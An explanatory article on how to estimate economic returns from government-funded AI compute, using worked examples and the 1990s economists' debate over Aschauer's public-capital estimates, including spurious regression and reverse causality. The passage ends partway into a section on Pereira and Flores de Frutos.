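# Forecasting the economic returns of state AI compute: lessons from the debate over public infrastructure

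## What governments are buying and what "return" means

State AI compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence that a government owns, subsidises or co-finances. Most of it consists of specialised chips in data centres, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the calculations needed to train and run AI models. Researchers, public services and companies use it. Governments pay for it partly for reasons that are largely non-economic, such as reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, but they also make an economic case, usually by comparing the return with the public money spent. In late 2026 the UK's business and science department published a report with a central estimate of £6 returned for every £1 of public spending on AI compute, according to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. Earlier that year the consultancy London Economics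 estimated a return of £8.30 for every £1 spent on an older national supercomputer, in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026). The meaning of such a ratio depends on what the government bought and how "return" is defined, since the word can refer to several quite different quantities.

### Four ways to pay for chips

The most familiar arrangement is the public research machine, a supercomputer that the state pays for, a university runs, and researchers apply to use. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has two: Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. The government has committed more than £350 million to them by 2030, according to *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. A small company can apply for up to 20,000 GPU hours (one chip working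 for one hour), and a large research partnership for up to 150,000. In November 2026 the machines ranked 15th and 117th among the world's supercomputers. The official evaluation that Salmon describes counted 414 projects from 43 UK universities.

Governments plan to buy much more. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), DSIT, then the UK's science ministry, promised over £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second). In June 2026 ministers announced a £750 million AI supercomputer that will join AIRR in 2030 (University of Bristol, *UK Sovereign AI*). Canada has set aside CA$980 million. In *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP* (2026), the computer scientist Raffel estimates that this would buy a cluster of around 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips, at roughly CA$100,000 per chip including the rest of the system. But the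 consultancy Technopolis, in a study that Salmon also covers, estimates that national programmes meet only about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced compute.

A government can instead subsidize the use of privately owned chips. India does much of its compute spending this way. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the IndiaAI Mission's budget at about Rs 10,000 crore (US$1.14 billion), though that sum also covers AI models and language tools. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers time on both federal machines and capacity that companies donate.

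The European Union's planned AI gigafactories are commercial data centres with public co-finance, and they would be far larger than anything described above. The July 2026 call for tenders is for up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips, compared with fewer than 6,500 in the two AIRR machines. Much of the public money is to be spent on computing time, which the EU's supercomputing body and its member states will buy from the consortia that build the sites, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

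The headline figure is €30 billion, of which the EU and member states are to provide €10 billion and private investors the rest, as DW (2026) reported. Much of this money is not yet committed. Open Future, a think tank, put the EU's firm commitment at around €1 billion, with any further EU funding dependent on its next long-term budget. In October the EU moved the deadline for bids to 3 December because none had come in, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU's official page, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), now also lists 4 February 2027. But in mid-November Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

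Finally, a state can buy shares in companies that supply or use compute, and so take part of any profit. Saudi Arabia has a state-backed AI company, HUMAIN. The UK has a £500 million fund called Sovereign AI. In November 2026 it invested in the chip designer Fractile alongside the British Business Bank, a state-owned lender, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The fund's companies can also receive up to 1 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, as the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* explains. If one of them prospers, it will be hard to tell whether the money, the GPU hours or something else was responsible.

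### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a government pays £100 million for a machine that works for five years and loses £20 million of its value each year. Work that uses the machine leads to output worth £100 million a year, after electricity and staff costs.

Without the machine, many of the same people would have rented chips, queued for another computer or chosen a different project. Suppose this would have led to output of £60 million a year. This outcome without the investment is called the counterfactual. The machine's real effect is the difference between the observed £100 million a year and the counterfactual, which is £40 million a year. Its additionality, the share of the observed benefit that would not have occurred otherwise, is 40%.

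Evaluators cannot observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, for instance by following applicants who narrowly missed getting time on the machine. A baseline from before users got access helps, and the UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* recommends planning for one early. But a baseline alone is not enough, because the users' output might have grown anyway. Asking users what they achieved does not help much. About two-fifths of AIRR's users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, but this does not show what they would have done with other chips.

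When a government co-finances a data centre, the question is whether the company would have built it without the public money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, points out that servers and other IT equipment make up most of the capital cost and are priced much the same everywhere. Only a very large subsidy therefore changes a project's economics much, and a smaller one may well go to a firm that would have built there anyway.

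### One machine, six headline numbers

Comparing the measures requires a few more invented facts. Of the £100 million purchase price, £70 million goes to foreign chip makers. The other £30 million goes to domestic builders and suppliers, who spend some of it again, raising GDP by £45 million while the work goes on. The country produces £1 trillion a year and already has £1 billion worth of public compute, so the new machine adds 10% to the stock.

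| Measure | Definition | The invented machine |
|---|---|---|
| "Contribution to GDP" | All output linked to the investment, often with nothing deducted for the counterfactual | £100m × 5 years = £500m |
| Benefit-cost ratio | Discounted benefits divided by discounted costs | £181m ÷ £100m, or £1.80 for every £1 |
| Marginal product | Extra annual output from one more £1 of capital, before depreciation | £40m ÷ £100m = 40% a year |
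| Annual rate of return | Marginal product minus economic depreciation, the yearly loss in value from wear and obsolescence | 40% − 20% = 20% a year |
| Short-run spending multiplier | Rise in GDP while the money is being spent, per £1 spent | £45m ÷ £100m = 0.45 |
| Output elasticity | Percentage rise in output when public compute rises by 1% and other inputs stay fixed | 0.004% ÷ 10% = 0.0004 |

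All six numbers are correct for the same machine. People make mistakes when they quote one as if it were another or calculate one from the wrong inputs.

The benefit-cost ratio is the easiest measure to get wrong, because so much goes into it. Discounting counts later money as worth less, here by 3.5% a year, so five annual payments of £40 million are worth £181 million, not £200 million. An analyst who ignored the counterfactual and counted the full £100 million a year would get £4.50 for every £1, and someone who read only the headline figure could not spot the error. It matters just as much whose spending is counted as the cost. If the gigafactories attract €2 of private money for every €1 of public money, the benefits per public euro will be three times the benefits per euro spent. The UK's £6 is a return on public spending alone, so if the total includes any co-financed projects, readers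 need to know who else paid.

A ratio also does not show how quickly an investment earns its return. The invented machine has an internal rate of return (the discount rate at which the benefits equal the cost) of about 29% a year. This is higher than the 20% in the table, which is calculated on the full purchase price every year even though the machine loses value. An asset with the same ratio of 1.8, but with its benefits spread equally over fifty years, would have an internal rate of return of only about 7.5%. Comparing the ratios for a computer and a bridge therefore gives little indication of which earns more per year.

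The spending multiplier would be 0.45 even if the machine were never used, because it counts only the economic activity created by the spending itself. It is reasonable to consider the multiplier in a recession, when builders are idle, but buying chips is a poor way to raise it in a country that imports them.

"Contribution to GDP" is the loosest of the six and produces the largest figures. The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 put the gain from AI at £400 billion by 2030. In October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the number came from a report that Google had commissioned, and gave the government's own range of £55 billion to £140 billion, according to Stan (2026), *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*. Both estimates cover AI in the whole economy, and neither is a return on state compute because neither is compared with the cost of a particular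 investment. Some claims do include a cost. The "5:1" return in Microsoft's *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows* compares £5 of growth in the economy with £1 of extra spending by companies on digital technology and skills, so it is not a benefit-cost ratio for public money, though it looks like one.

### Return to whom

Suppose tax takes 35p of every extra pound of output. The hypothetical machine then brings the treasury £14 million a year, worth £63 million after discounting, or 63p for every £1 it paid. The country as a whole still gets £1.80 for each £1, so the purchase may be sensible, but a minister who says it "pays for itself" is wrong, because the treasury never gets its money back. This gap between the two returns is normal for public investment. If the treasury holds equity, it does somewhat better when things go well, since it can also collect dividends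 or sell its shares.

The return to society includes spillovers, which are benefits to people or firms who neither paid for the activity nor carried it out. For example, a university team might use the machine to train a model of how metals corrode and publish it, and a ship repairer might then use the model to save money. If £10 million of the £40 million a year comes from spillovers, leaving them out would cut the ratio from £1.80 to £1.35. Spillovers can also be harmful, and the World Bank's *Compute* lists environmental costs alongside productivity gains. A national return should exclude spillovers that go abroad, such as savings at a foreign shipyard that downloads the model.

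Spillovers are the best economic argument for public money here, since no private buyer would pay for benefits that go to others. They are also very hard to measure. For example, data centres cluster around Northern Virginia, Dublin and London, but Frontier Economics' *Data centres* cautions that this may be because those places have power, good connections and large markets, rather than because each centre helps its neighbours.

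### The production function

Economists who want the return on public capital in general, and not on one machine, usually start from a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from what it puts in. Public capital is the stock of long-lived productive assets that government provides, such as roads, water systems and research machines. In words: output depends on how much equipment and how many buildings private firms have, how much labour they employ, how much public capital there is, and how efficiently people combine all of it. In symbols:

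Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)·G^θ

Y is output, K private capital, L labour and G public capital. A stands for efficiency, which in practice means everything that the other terms leave out. The exponents are output elasticities. If a is 0.3, then 1% more private capital raises output by about 0.3%. The exponents on K and L add up to one, so doubling both of them doubles output while public capital stays the same. Everything that matters for public investment is in θ. If θ is zero, public capital adds nothing; if it is 0.1, doubling public capital raises output by about 7%. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum,

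log Y = log A + a·log K + (1−a)·log L + θ·log G

and researchers can then estimate θ statistically, from records of output and inputs across years or regions.

With an elasticity of θ, raising G by 1% costs 0.01·G and adds 0.01·θ·Y to annual output, so the marginal product, which is the extra output divided by the cost, is θ·Y/G. In the invented country, Y/G is £1 trillion over £1 billion, or 1,000, so an elasticity of 0.0004 gives the 40% in the table. Any error in the elasticity is also multiplied by 1,000. If the true elasticity were 0.0002, the marginal product would be 20% a year, and depreciation would reduce the net return to zero. National statistics are far too imprecise to distinguish 0.0002 from 0.0004, which is probably one reason why evaluators of single machines add up benefits project by project instead.

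*Data centre access and local economic growth* (Bater, 2025), research that the consultancy Public First shared with the chip maker Nvidia, reports that doubling access to data centres could raise local output by up to 2.07%, a potential gain of £36.5 billion for the UK. A 2.07% increase corresponds to an elasticity θ of about 0.03 in the formula above. Turning this elasticity into a return would require knowing how much it costs to double access, because access is not measured in money.

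David Aschauer's very high estimate of θ for American public capital in 1989 set off a long argument among economists. That argument is a useful test for compute forecasts because it re-examined the same steps, from correlation to cause and from elasticity to return, using decades of data that nobody yet has for AI chips. Roads and chips differ in important ways, though. A road serves one place for decades, while computing hardware needs frequent replacement and, as the World Bank stresses, its services trade easily across borders.

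## How the 1989 estimates turned a correlation into a very high return

Growth in output per hour in American private business outside farming fell from 2.5% a year between 1948 and 1969 to 1.1% between 1969 and 1987, and nobody could fully explain why. Economists blamed oil prices, a wave of inexperienced workers, pollution rules and weaker research spending. Alicia Munnell (1990), then head of research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, concluded in *Why Has Productivity Growth Declined?* that none of these was a major cause. Government building had also slowed, and growth in the stock of nonmilitary public capital fell from 4.1% a year in the earlier period to 1.6% in the later one. Economists had largely ignored public capital until Aschauer (1989) added it to the production function in *Is public expenditure productive?*

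### The regression

Aschauer used annual figures for American private business from 1949 to 1985, which gave him 37 observations. In one version of his equation he assumed that doubling private capital, labour and public capital together would exactly double output. The three elasticities then add up to one, and the production function becomes

log(Y/K) = log A + b·log(L/K) + θ·log(G/K)

where b is the elasticity for labour. In words, the output from each dollar of private capital depends on how much labour and how much public capital go with it. Aschauer let efficiency, A, follow a steady trend. He also included the share of factory capacity in use, so that booms and recessions would not distort the result.

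The value of θ that fitted best was about 0.39. In years when the country had 1% more public capital relative to private capital, each dollar of private capital tended to produce about 0.39% more, after allowing for labour, the trend and the business cycle. Aschauer interpreted this as an effect of the public capital. Roads, airports, sewers, water systems and the like, which he called core infrastructure, had the most explanatory power and military capital had very little, according to the abstract of *Is Public Expenditure Productive?*

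Multiplying this elasticity by the fall in public capital growth gives an estimate of how much public capital contributed to the productivity slowdown. The figures come from Aschauer's half of Aschauer and Holtz-Eakin (1993), *Public Infrastructure Investment*, a pair of opposed essays. Public capital grew 4.31% a year in the 1960s and 2.00% in the 1970s, a drop of 2.31 percentage points. Multiplied by 0.39, that is 0.90 points of annual output growth. Labour productivity growth fell by 1.59 points between the same decades, so public capital would account for 57% of the fall. *Infrastructure and the Economy*, Aschauer's summary for general readers, put the share at up to 60%. The share depends heavily on θ, though. When Aschauer assumed in 1993 that a dollar of public capital produced no more than a dollar of private capital, the same calculation explained only about 11% of the slowdown,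 or about 20% if he also counted the private investment that public capital encourages.

Munnell ran similar regressions on data up to 1987 and got elasticities between 0.31 and 0.39. Using 0.34, she attributed 1.1 points of the 1.4-point fall in productivity growth to public capital. But her estimates for labour looked too low. One version gave 0.56 for private capital and 0.33 for public capital, which left only 0.11 for labour. In competitive markets, labour's elasticity should be close to its share of income, which is about 65%. Munnell suspected that the equation lacked some important variable, but the ones she tried did not solve the problem. She then forced private and public capital to have the same elasticity, which gave 0.34 for each and 0.32 for labour. Because the labour estimate was still only half of labour's share of income, the equation is weak evidence about roads.

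### From 0.39 to 70 cents a year

*On the economic effects of public infrastructure investment*, a survey by Pereira and Andraz (2010), reports the usual reading of Aschauer's estimates, which is that an extra dollar of public capital adds about 70 cents to output every year. This marginal product equals θ·Y/G, where θ is the elasticity of output with respect to public capital, Y is annual output and G is the public capital stock. With Aschauer's elasticity of 0.39, the formula gives 70 cents if public capital was worth about 56% of a year's output (0.39 ÷ 0.70).

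Published returns differ even with the same elasticity, because authors measure G and Y differently. Aschauer's 1993 essay gives public capital as a share of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP. With θ at 0.39, those shares imply the following returns.

| Public capital counted | Share of GNP | Extra output per year from $1 more |
|---|---|---|
| All non-military, 1970 | 48.9% | $0.80 |
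| All non-military, 1990 | 40.6% | $0.96 |
| Core infrastructure only, 1990 | 22.0% | $1.77 |

All three figures are above 70 cents partly because they use GNP, which is the wrong measure of output here. Aschauer's regression explained the output of private business, which is smaller than GNP. If business produced four-fifths of GNP, for example, public capital worth 45% of GNP would be worth 56% of business output, and the return would be 70 cents.

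The $1.77 figure has a further problem, since it combines an elasticity for all public capital with the value of only about half of that capital. Calculating the return on core infrastructure requires an elasticity for core infrastructure alone. Munnell estimated this at 0.39, compared with 0.33 for all non-military public capital in the same version of the equation. Her core stock was worth $1,196 billion and the total $1,887 billion, so the return on core infrastructure was nearly twice the return on public capital as a whole. The formula uses G/Y, which is easy to confuse with the ratio of public to private capital because the two are similar in size. Aschauer put the ratio of public to private capital at between 44% and 59%.

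### "Implausible"

Critics could challenge these returns without new data. Edward Gramlich, an economist who reviewed the debate in 1994, calculated that the 0.39 elasticity implied 70 cents to $1 of extra output a year for every dollar invested. At the top of that range, public capital would pay for itself within a year, which he found implausible. Charles Schultze of the Brookings Institution pointed out that the estimates implied $1 of infrastructure added as much to productivity as $4 of private business capital, and called them "grossly inflated".

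His colleague Henry Aaron calculated the return on core infrastructure alone and got 146% a year, compared with 21% to 29% for private capital. At that rate an investment would pay for itself in just over eight months. Aaron also calculated that the country would need about five times its existing core infrastructure before the return fell to that of private capital, and he could not think where it would all go.

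Pereira and Andraz trace an even bolder inference to Reich (1991), that public capital would pay for itself almost three times over in extra tax revenue. If taxes took a quarter of the extra output, an annual return of 70 cents on each dollar would bring in 17.5 cents a year. That adds up to about $3 in 17 years if the asset does not wear out and nobody discounts later revenue. The hypothetical AI machine in the earlier example, whose output was worth buying, returned only 63p in tax per £1. If roads did so much better, governments could have borrowed to build them, repaid the debt from the extra tax revenue and cut other taxes. American states and cities owned about 85% of the non-military capital, and they did not behave as if this were true. This is some evidence against the estimate, although much of the extra revenue would have gone to Washington or to other states.

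The surprising estimate could still be right, because one road serves many industries at once, and a serious shortage could last for decades when no market decides how many roads there are. In his 1993 reply, Aschauer complained that critics rarely offered direct evidence. Those who did relied on cost-benefit studies, which he thought understated the return because they used discount rates that were too high and missed effects elsewhere in the economy. His point about discount rates does not help much, because a high rate lowers the present value of a project's benefits but does not change the extra output it produces each year. Effects elsewhere in the economy could explain part of the gap, but he did not show that they were large enough.

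Aschauer also argued that many of the lower estimates were not comparable with his own. Some covered only highways, some only single states, whose roads also help their neighbours, and others only manufacturing. Since manufacturing made up about 20% of private output, he suggested multiplying its estimated return by five. This works if other industries benefit as much as manufacturing does. He cited partial support from a German study by Conrad and Seitz, in which returns were about the same in trade and transport as in manufacturing, but lower in construction.

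He ended with a much weaker claim, that more public investment would raise future living standards as long as its return exceeded the economy's growth rate and people paid for it by consuming less. An investment that returned 10% a year could meet those conditions, so the claim, even if true, is not evidence for a return of 70 cents a year per dollar invested.

### What a successful replication settles

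Thirty years after Aschauer's paper appeared, Clarke and Batina (2019) replicated it in *A Replication of "Is Public Expenditure Productive?"*. The original has more than 2,200 citations. They collected the data from the sources he had named, followed his methods and reproduced his main results. The results also held up when they extended the series to 2015, tried other data sources and used newer statistical methods designed for series that trend over time. The correlation was therefore not the result of an arithmetic error or limited to the years 1949 to 1985.

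However, the replication could not show that public capital caused the extra output. New roads might make firms more productive in one country, while in another, growing firms might pay more tax, which the government spends on roads that do little for business. Output and public capital would rise and fall together in both, so the same regression can produce a large θ for either country, and repeating it carefully will produce the same θ again. Thirty more years of data help show that the pattern lasts, but they still come from one country, where many other things were changing too.

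Clarke and Batina also ran Granger causality tests. Despite the name, these tests show only whether past values of one series help to predict another. If a government builds roads where it expects growth, the result can be positive even if the roads contribute nothing to that growth. Pereira and Andraz argue that researchers cannot draw conclusions about causality from single-equation estimates either, even after correcting for output and public capital influencing each other. Researchers who used regional data, or looked at year-to-year changes, often found much smaller effects.

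### The same formula with a very small stock

For AI compute the conversion causes an additional problem, which would remain even if economists had settled the question of causation. Take the invented country again, with GDP of £1,000 billion and £1 billion worth of state compute. Suppose an analyst has no estimate for compute and borrows an elasticity of 0.01, which seems cautious next to 0.39. The marginal product is

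0.01 × 1,000 ÷ 1 = 10

so each extra £1 of compute would add £10 to GDP every year, a return of 1,000% before depreciation. With an elasticity of 0.001 the return would still be 100%. Aschauer's 0.39 would give 39,000%.

These results arise because the stock of compute is small. Adding 1% to American public capital in 1990 cost about 0.4% of GNP, or roughly $22 billion, while adding 1% to the invented country's compute costs £10 million. An analyst who assumes an elasticity of 0.01 is therefore assuming, without examining any of the machines' users, that this £10 million adds £100 million a year to output.

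A constant elasticity may be a reasonable approximation within the range of the data. In the years Aschauer listed between 1960 and 1990, American public capital was between about 41% and 49% of GNP. The hypothetical compute stock is 0.1% of GDP, some 400 times smaller. Aaron had warned that such formulas become unreliable far outside the range of the data, and he was discussing only a fivefold increase.

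With such a small stock, the formula also gives absurd results for large changes in compute. If the elasticity of output to computing power were a constant 0.01, losing 99% of the state's compute would cut GDP by 4.5%, or £45 billion a year, even though the lost equipment was worth less than £1 billion. Losing all of it would reduce GDP to zero, yet countries managed without state AI compute until recently. At the same elasticity, Britain's planned twentyfold expansion of its public AI machines would alone make the economy 3% larger.

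Another difficulty is that companies own most of the chips. Suppose the invented country has £50 billion worth of AI compute, of which the state owns 2%, and the elasticity of output to all compute is 0.01. If private owners do not react, 1% more state compute raises the total by only 0.02%. The elasticity for state compute alone is then 0.0002, and its marginal product is 20% a year, the same as for private chips, as one would expect if they do the same work. The analyst got 1,000% by applying an elasticity that might suit all the country's compute to the state's 2% of it.

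A small stock can still earn a high return. The first large machine in a country whose researchers have nothing comparable may be worth far more than the tenth. Ramey (2021), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Infrastructure Investment*, uses a production function much like the one above and finds that public investment raises long-run output more when the economy starts with less public capital than would be best. The value of the next road project can also differ greatly from the average. *An Empirical Approach to Public Capital Infrastructure and Economic Activity*, a review of the literature, notes that the value of any link depends on all the others, so measuring the stock in money allows an estimate only of the network's average past return.

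But the analyst cannot use the formula to show that the country has too little compute, because the best size for the stock also depends on θ. Suppose chips must earn 25% a year, 20% to cover depreciation and 5% for the cost of capital. The best stock is then about θ × £1,000 billion ÷ 0.25. If θ is 0.0004, that is £1.6 billion, a little more than the country already has. If θ is 0.01, it is £40 billion. An analyst who borrows the higher figure is therefore assuming that the country needs forty times as much state compute as it owns.

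## Reverse causality and shared trends

Aschauer estimated θ using data from one country, where output and public capital both rose for most of four decades. Such an estimate can be too high for two reasons. First, two series that trend upwards can look closely related even when neither affects the other. Second, causation may run the other way, because rich or fast-growing places build more. Each problem has its own standard remedy, and when economists applied these remedies in the early 1990s, most of Aschauer's effect disappeared. Economists still partly disagree about whether the remedies removed an error or discarded good evidence.

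### Correlated because both are rising

A series is stationary if it keeps returning to the same average and varies by about the same amount in every period, as annual rainfall does in a stable climate. GDP and the stock of roads are not stationary. In the simplest non-stationary series, a random walk, each year's value is last year's value plus a random change, so every change has a permanent effect. Two unrelated random walks will often drift in the same direction for decades. An ordinary regression counts each year of that drift as new evidence of a relationship, so it can produce a close fit and a small margin of error even when the series are unrelated. Economists call this a spurious regression.

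John Tatom, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, thought that Aschauer's result came from a shared trend. In *Public Capital and Private Sector Performance* (1991), he compared American output per worker with public capital per worker from 1947 to 1989. The correlation between the two (in logarithms) was 0.95, but the correlation between their yearly changes was −0.03, so a year in which public capital grew unusually fast was no more likely than any other to be a good year for productivity. The 1980s also did not fit the theory that public capital drives productivity. From 1982 to 1989, public capital per worker fell by 1.6% a year, while growth in output per worker recovered from roughly zero to 1.8% a year.

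Non-stationary series can still have a genuine long-run relationship. The prices of gold in London and New York both wander, but they never wander far apart, because traders would profit from the gap. Economists call such series cointegrated. To test for this, they fit the regression and check whether the errors it leaves are stationary. If they are, the levels of the series contain usable information about the long run. If they are not, the usual advice is to work with first differences, which are the changes from one year to the next. The production function then becomes

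Δlog(Y/K) = g + b·Δlog(L/K) + θ·Δlog(G/K)

where Δ means "change since last year" and g is the steady growth of efficiency. The θ in this equation is the same as before, but only year-to-year movements can now reveal it.

Tatom corrected the estimate in stages. With revised data for 1949 to 1973, an equation much like Aschauer's gave an elasticity of 0.277. He then extended the data to 1989, added the price of energy and let the efficiency trend slow, which lowered the elasticity to 0.132. Oil prices had jumped in 1973, soon after public capital began to grow more slowly, so an equation without energy prices could wrongly attribute the harm from higher oil prices to the slowdown in public capital. When he estimated the equation in first differences, the elasticity was 0.042, which he could not distinguish from zero.

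Tatom's estimate of 0.042 has a 95% range of roughly −0.21 to 0.30. This range excludes Aschauer's estimate of 0.39 but includes 0.15, which would still be a large effect. Tatom's results therefore do not support his conclusion that the evidence rejected the idea that public capital raises private output.

Sturm and de Haan (1994), in *Is public expenditure really productive*, similarly found that Aschauer's variables were neither stationary nor cointegrated, and that his model failed entirely when estimated in first differences. Dutch data gave similar results. But cointegration tests are unreliable with only about forty annual observations, and their results depend on which variables the equation includes. Clarke and Batina's replication also held up with methods designed for trending series. Aschauer's regression therefore may not have been spurious in this technical sense. If the two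 series are linked, the direction of the link still needs explaining.

### Rich states build more

One way to get more evidence is to compare many places over the same years. The best-known attempt, Munnell's *How Does Public Infrastructure Affect Regional Economic Performance*, covers 48 American states from 1970 to 1986. Nobody published figures for each state's capital, so she estimated them. For public capital, she added up each state's yearly investment, allowed for depreciation and divided the national total in proportion to the results. She lacked investment data for most private capital, so she divided the national private total according to how much farming, manufacturing and other business each state had.

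Her 816 observations gave an elasticity of 0.15 for public capital, less than half the national estimate. Her estimates implied that an extra dollar of either public or private capital added about 35 cents a year to output, which is far easier to believe than 70 cents or more from public capital. Her figures for labour and private capital were also close to what economists expected.

States differ in ways that the measured inputs don't capture, such as harbours, oil, climate and the mix of industries. A state with such advantages produces more from the same labour and capital. It also collects more tax, and its voters may want better roads and schools. A regression that compares rich states with poor ones will therefore overstate how much roads add to output, because some of the difference comes from these other advantages.

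The standard remedy is to give each state its own constant, or fixed effect, which absorbs any advantage that lasts throughout the period. This amounts to subtracting each state's average from its figures, so the regression compares Ohio in 1985 with Ohio in 1975, not with Texas. In 1991 Eisner, an economist at Northwestern University, used Munnell's data to separate comparisons between states from comparisons within each state over time.

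| What the regression compares | Private capital | Labour | Public capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different states in the same year | 0.304 | 0.589 | 0.165 |
| Each state with itself over time | 0.292 | 0.768 | −0.026 |
| Year-to-year changes | −0.032 | 0.831 | −0.007 |

Munnell's estimate of 0.15 came almost entirely from differences between states. States with more public capital produced more, but a state that added public capital did not produce more than would be expected from its labour and private capital. Eisner thought his results left open whether public capital raised output or prosperous states simply bought more of it.

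Three years later Holtz-Eakin (1994), in *Public-Sector Capital and the Productivity Puzzle*, reached a firmer conclusion. He estimated state production functions and found essentially no role for public capital once he controlled for lasting differences between states. Only estimates without such controls found a large role. McGuire, Porter and Garcia-Mila (1996), in *The Effect of Public Capital in State-Level Production Functions Reconsidered*, studied three types of public capital in 48 states from 1970 to 1983. They tested systematically for fixed effects, non-stationarity, measurement error and the possibility that output drives private inputs. Their preferred version used first differences with a fixed effect for each state, which allows each state its own long-run growth rate. In that version, labour and private capital had significant effects, but none of the three types of public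 capital did.

Fixed effects do not always eliminate the estimated effect of public capital. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Production Function Methods*, McGuire found in 1992 that public capital had a positive and significant effect even with fixed state effects, and that the effect was strongest for highways. When Eisner compared each state with itself over time and split public capital into parts, highways had an elasticity of 0.077 and water and sewer systems 0.079, both statistically significant. All other public capital, mainly buildings such as schools and hospitals, had an elasticity of −0.115. Building a school is unlikely to reduce a state's output, so the negative figure suggests that the regression was still picking up something other than the effect of the capital. For instance, states may have put up public buildings when their economies were weak. Fixed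 effects would not correct for such a response, because they remove only lasting differences between states.

### A government that chooses well

A government's reaction to output can bias the estimate severely, and a little algebra shows by how much. de la Fuente (2010), in *Infrastructures and productivity*, sets the problem out as two equations. In a stripped-down version, let y be the logarithm of output and p the logarithm of public capital:

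y = θ·p + e

p = c·y + v

The first equation is the effect that economists want to measure, with e standing for everything else that moves output. The second is the government's behaviour. It builds more when output is higher, to a degree c, and v stands for its other reasons for building. When e rises, output rises, and the government then builds more. The regression sees high output and high public capital together and gives the capital the credit. If e and v are unrelated, the estimate in a large sample is

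θ + c(1 − cθ)·Var(e) ÷ [c²·Var(e) + Var(v)]

where Var measures how much each term varies. Suppose that roads are useless, so θ is zero, and that the government keeps its road stock in proportion to output, so c is 1. If e and v vary equally, the estimated elasticity is 0.5. If the government has fewer other reasons for building, so that v varies only a quarter as much as e, the estimate rises to 0.8. The more closely public investment follows the economy, the more productive it appears.

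Ramey demonstrated the same problem in a simulated economy where she had set the true elasticity at 0.05. When technology in this economy improves, every input becomes more valuable, so firms invest more, and the government, which always does what is best for households, builds more public capital. As a researcher with real data would, Ramey measured productivity, meaning the output that labour and private capital do not account for, and regressed it on public capital. The estimate was 0.64, almost thirteen times the true value.

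If better technology raises output by 1% in the long run, private and public capital also grow by 1%, because firms and the government keep them in proportion to output, while labour stays the same. If the elasticity of private capital is a, measured productivity rises by (1 − a)%. Dividing this by the 1% rise in public capital gives an estimate of 1 − a, which is 0.64 under the common assumption that a is 0.36. The regression would give the same estimate whether the true elasticity of public capital were 0.01 or 0.1, because the calculation doesn't depend on it.

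No real government is so consistent, but Ramey found signs of the same bias in American data. She started with a 2017 estimate by Bouakez, Guillard and Roulleau-Pasdeloup, who found an elasticity of 0.065. Their equation controlled for two other sources of productivity, the stock of research and development and the workforce's education and skills. When Ramey removed these controls, the estimate rose to 0.33, close to the early results of Aschauer and Munnell. With the controls included, the series were cointegrated, which suggests that earlier researchers failed to find a stable long-run relationship because they left out important variables.

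The 0.065 estimate is probably too low, though. Public capital such as laboratories and universities contributes to research and education, so holding research and education fixed leaves out part of its effect. Ramey considers the figure very likely a lower bound.

Aschauer knew of the danger and tried to address it by using past values of the variables in place of current ones, reasoning that this year's output cannot have caused last year's road building. This was common practice in the late 1980s, but Ramey notes that economists now know it requires implausible assumptions in most work of this kind. Like Granger tests, it can fail because a government may build ahead of the growth it expects.

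### Slow effects and benefits that cross borders

Defenders of the high estimates had two main replies. One was that first-differencing, which relates each year's change in output to the same year's change in capital, removes the slow effects of capital along with the shared trend. Eisner asked who would expect a sewer system or highway built at the start of a year to raise output in that same year. Firms take years to move towards a new road or reorganise their deliveries around it. First-differencing also makes measurement errors worse, because an error that is small relative to the whole stock of roads may be large relative to one year's addition to it.

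Eisner's table supports this complaint. In year-to-year changes, his estimated elasticity for private capital is also near zero, at −0.032. Private capital clearly does contribute to output, so the test was evidently poor at detecting the effect of any kind of capital. Yet when Eisner allowed for delays of up to six years, he still found no significant positive effect of public capital within states. McGuire and her colleagues also used year-to-year changes, and they found an effect of private inputs but not of public capital. Slow effects are a good reason to distrust an estimate of zero, but they don't show that the elasticity of public capital is 0.39.

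The other reply, from Aschauer, was that a state's roads also help its neighbours, a benefit that state-level regressions miss. The Federal Highway Administration reported that some economists think state data may systematically understate the value of public capital for this reason. That would explain why national estimates were more than twice Munnell's.

If this reply is right and benefits spill across state borders, estimates should rise when neighbouring states are combined into regions, because more of the spillover then falls inside the area being measured. Holtz-Eakin found essentially the same results for regions as for states and concluded that spillovers between states were not important. This test is not decisive, because combining states leaves fewer and more similar observations, and some benefits may reach the whole country. Still, spillovers would have to exceed the entire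 benefit inside the state to reconcile 0.15 with 0.39, and an effect that large should have shown up in the regional estimates.

### Why 0.63 is not a higher estimate of the same thing

In an influential 1999 study, Alfredo Pereira and Rafael Flores de Frutos corrected for trends and reverse causality and still found a very large effect. They reported that a 1% rise in American public capital eventually raised private output by 0.63%. This figure and Aschauer's 0.39 measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that better methods raised the estimate.

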